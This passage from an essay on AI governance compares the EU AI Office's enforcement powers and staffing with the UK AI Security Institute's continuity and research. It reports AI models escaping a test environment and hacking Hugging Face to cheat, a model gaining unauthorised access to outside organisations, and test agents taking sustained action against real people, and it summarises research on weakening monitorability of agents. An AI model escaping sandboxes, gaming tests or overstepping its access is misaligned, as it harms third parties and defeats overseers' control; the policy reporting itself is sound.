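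Parliament and the governments also fixed the new dates in law instead of tying them to the progress of the standards, so a future commissioner who wants more time will need another law.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do and did not weaken the rules for the most capable models. The office now supervises many AI systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

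The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). European politicians delayed some rules and quickly brought in another in the same package.

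### The first months of enforcement

For a year after August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission could not penalise breaches. The AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained how they assessed and reduced the risks of their models.

The limits of this arrangement became clear in spring 2026, when European officials wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it once the enforcement powers began in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered access to a new model.

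Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover, according to the European Commission.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be prepared. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra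 questions.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. That same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

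In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission was still gathering information at that point.

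The main obstacle so far is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue puts the testing of unreleased models outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office may be unable to penalise either company for what its models did during tests, however long the investigators stay in their jobs.

The powers took effect on the date legislators had set two years earlier, although the commissioner in charge had changed and the Commission had turned against other parts of the act. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, was still unfinished when he left office. The Commission needed no comparable rule before sending its requests, because the statute already gave it the power to send them.

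### Britain's technology secretaries

British ministers can leave even sooner than the heads of American agencies. Michelle Donelan became the first secretary of state for science, innovation and technology in February 2023. Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave for about three months that year. Peter Kyle took over in July 2024, when Labour won the general election, and Liz Kendall replaced him in a reshuffle in September 2025. Donelan and Kyle served an average of about 15 months, slightly less than half the average for FTC chairs.

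The government announced the institute under Donelan in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and built it from a task force set up earlier that year. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He did not need Parliament's approval, because the institute is part of his old department and no statute defines its duties.

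Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to establish suitable laws. Kyle left the department fourteen months later without introducing a bill.

The Guardian reported in February 2025, midway through Kyle's time in office, that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, so his later departure did not cause the delay. Keir Starmer was prime minister throughout. Still, a minister who expected to stay for five years might have tried harder to revive the bill, since Kyle's successor can treat it as someone else's promise.

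### Who stayed at the institute

In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced the AI Security Institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis. Some of the institute's researchers have also left, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who went to the European AI Office.

Senior scientists provided more continuity. Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined the AI Security Institute in 2024 and contributed to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then, the institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in two years, under two governments and three technology secretaries.

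A better test of technical continuity is whether researchers follow up their own work. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which checked those predictions against the institute's own pre-release tests of models.

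A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model read its actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything dangerous. This works only if the agent's behaviour and reasoning reveal what it is doing. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Four of the five people who wrote the May report also worked on the December one, which had eight authors. The reports were only seven months apart, but two of the four, Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom, had also contributed to the trends report a year earlier. The team made a prediction, tested it using the institute's access to unreleased models, and reported an unwelcome result. The subject of the work also suggests that the change of name altered less than critics feared, because an agent that escapes supervision is a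 classic concern of AI safety research.

The institute had a serious failure in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during one of its cybersecurity tests and taken sustained action against real people. It stopped its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, added monitoring during tests and reviewed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff continuity probably helped the institute recover within about two months, though it had not prevented the incident.

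### What turnover costs the civil service

The institute's stability is unusual in British government. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, studied staff turnover in *Moving On*, a 2019 report by Tom Sasse and Emma Norris. Some departments were losing 20 to 25 percent of their staff each year, counting people who moved to other departments. The report estimated that turnover cost the civil service £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity.

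There were more than 400,000 civil servants at the time, so even the higher figure comes to less than £200 each. That figure leaves out the harm to policies and projects when the people who understand them leave, which is harder to price and probably larger.

At those rates, between 24 and 34 percent of a British department's staff would still be there after 4.9 years, if everyone were equally likely to leave. For contract agents at the European AI Office, the figure was at most 18 percent. Over two years, the European agents' figure is higher, at up to 67 percent compared with 56 to 64 percent for the British officials, so the six-year limit does the most harm in long cases.

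Sasse and Norris blamed much of the movement on pay, because officials could often get a rise only by changing jobs. The AI Security Institute has partly avoided this problem by paying its technical staff well above normal civil service rates. It has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year before tax. At the European AI Office, a specialist with more than five years' experience could expect about €56,000 a year after tax in 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one is before tax and at the top of the scale, but the British institute can clearly offer its best people more.

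The European office also recruits from a narrower pool, because applicants for its contract jobs must be EU citizens and pass the Commission's standard tests. Pay and these rules explain its early hiring difficulties better than turnover does. European Business Review, in an undated comparison, reported about 85 staff at the European office and more than 150 at the British institute.

### Legal powers and voluntary access

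In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The British institute published its own measurements a few weeks later. It could take them because developers let it test their models before release, as they have through every change of minister. But the institute could do nothing if a developer refused access or ignored its findings. The AI Office can insist on an answer, though it has fewer specialists to judge whether the answer is right.

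Tenure explains little of this difference. European legislators passed a law and British ministers did not, and the most important decisions came from politicians who changed their minds while in office. Virkkunen accepted a delay she had opposed, and Kyle put off a bill his party had promised.

The British institute has also survived because a Labour government kept it after a Conservative government founded it. A technology secretary who thought it useless could have closed it or changed its work, as American commerce secretaries have done with the testing centre. The AI Office is better protected because its main duties are in a statute that only the European Parliament and the member states' governments together can change.

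Tenure may matter more in Brussels later. If the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic took as long as the FTC's case against Meta, they would end in mid-2031. Before then, a new Commission is due to take office in late 2029, and the 27 technology specialists the AI Office recruited in 2024 will reach the six-year limit in about 2030 unless they have found another kind of post.
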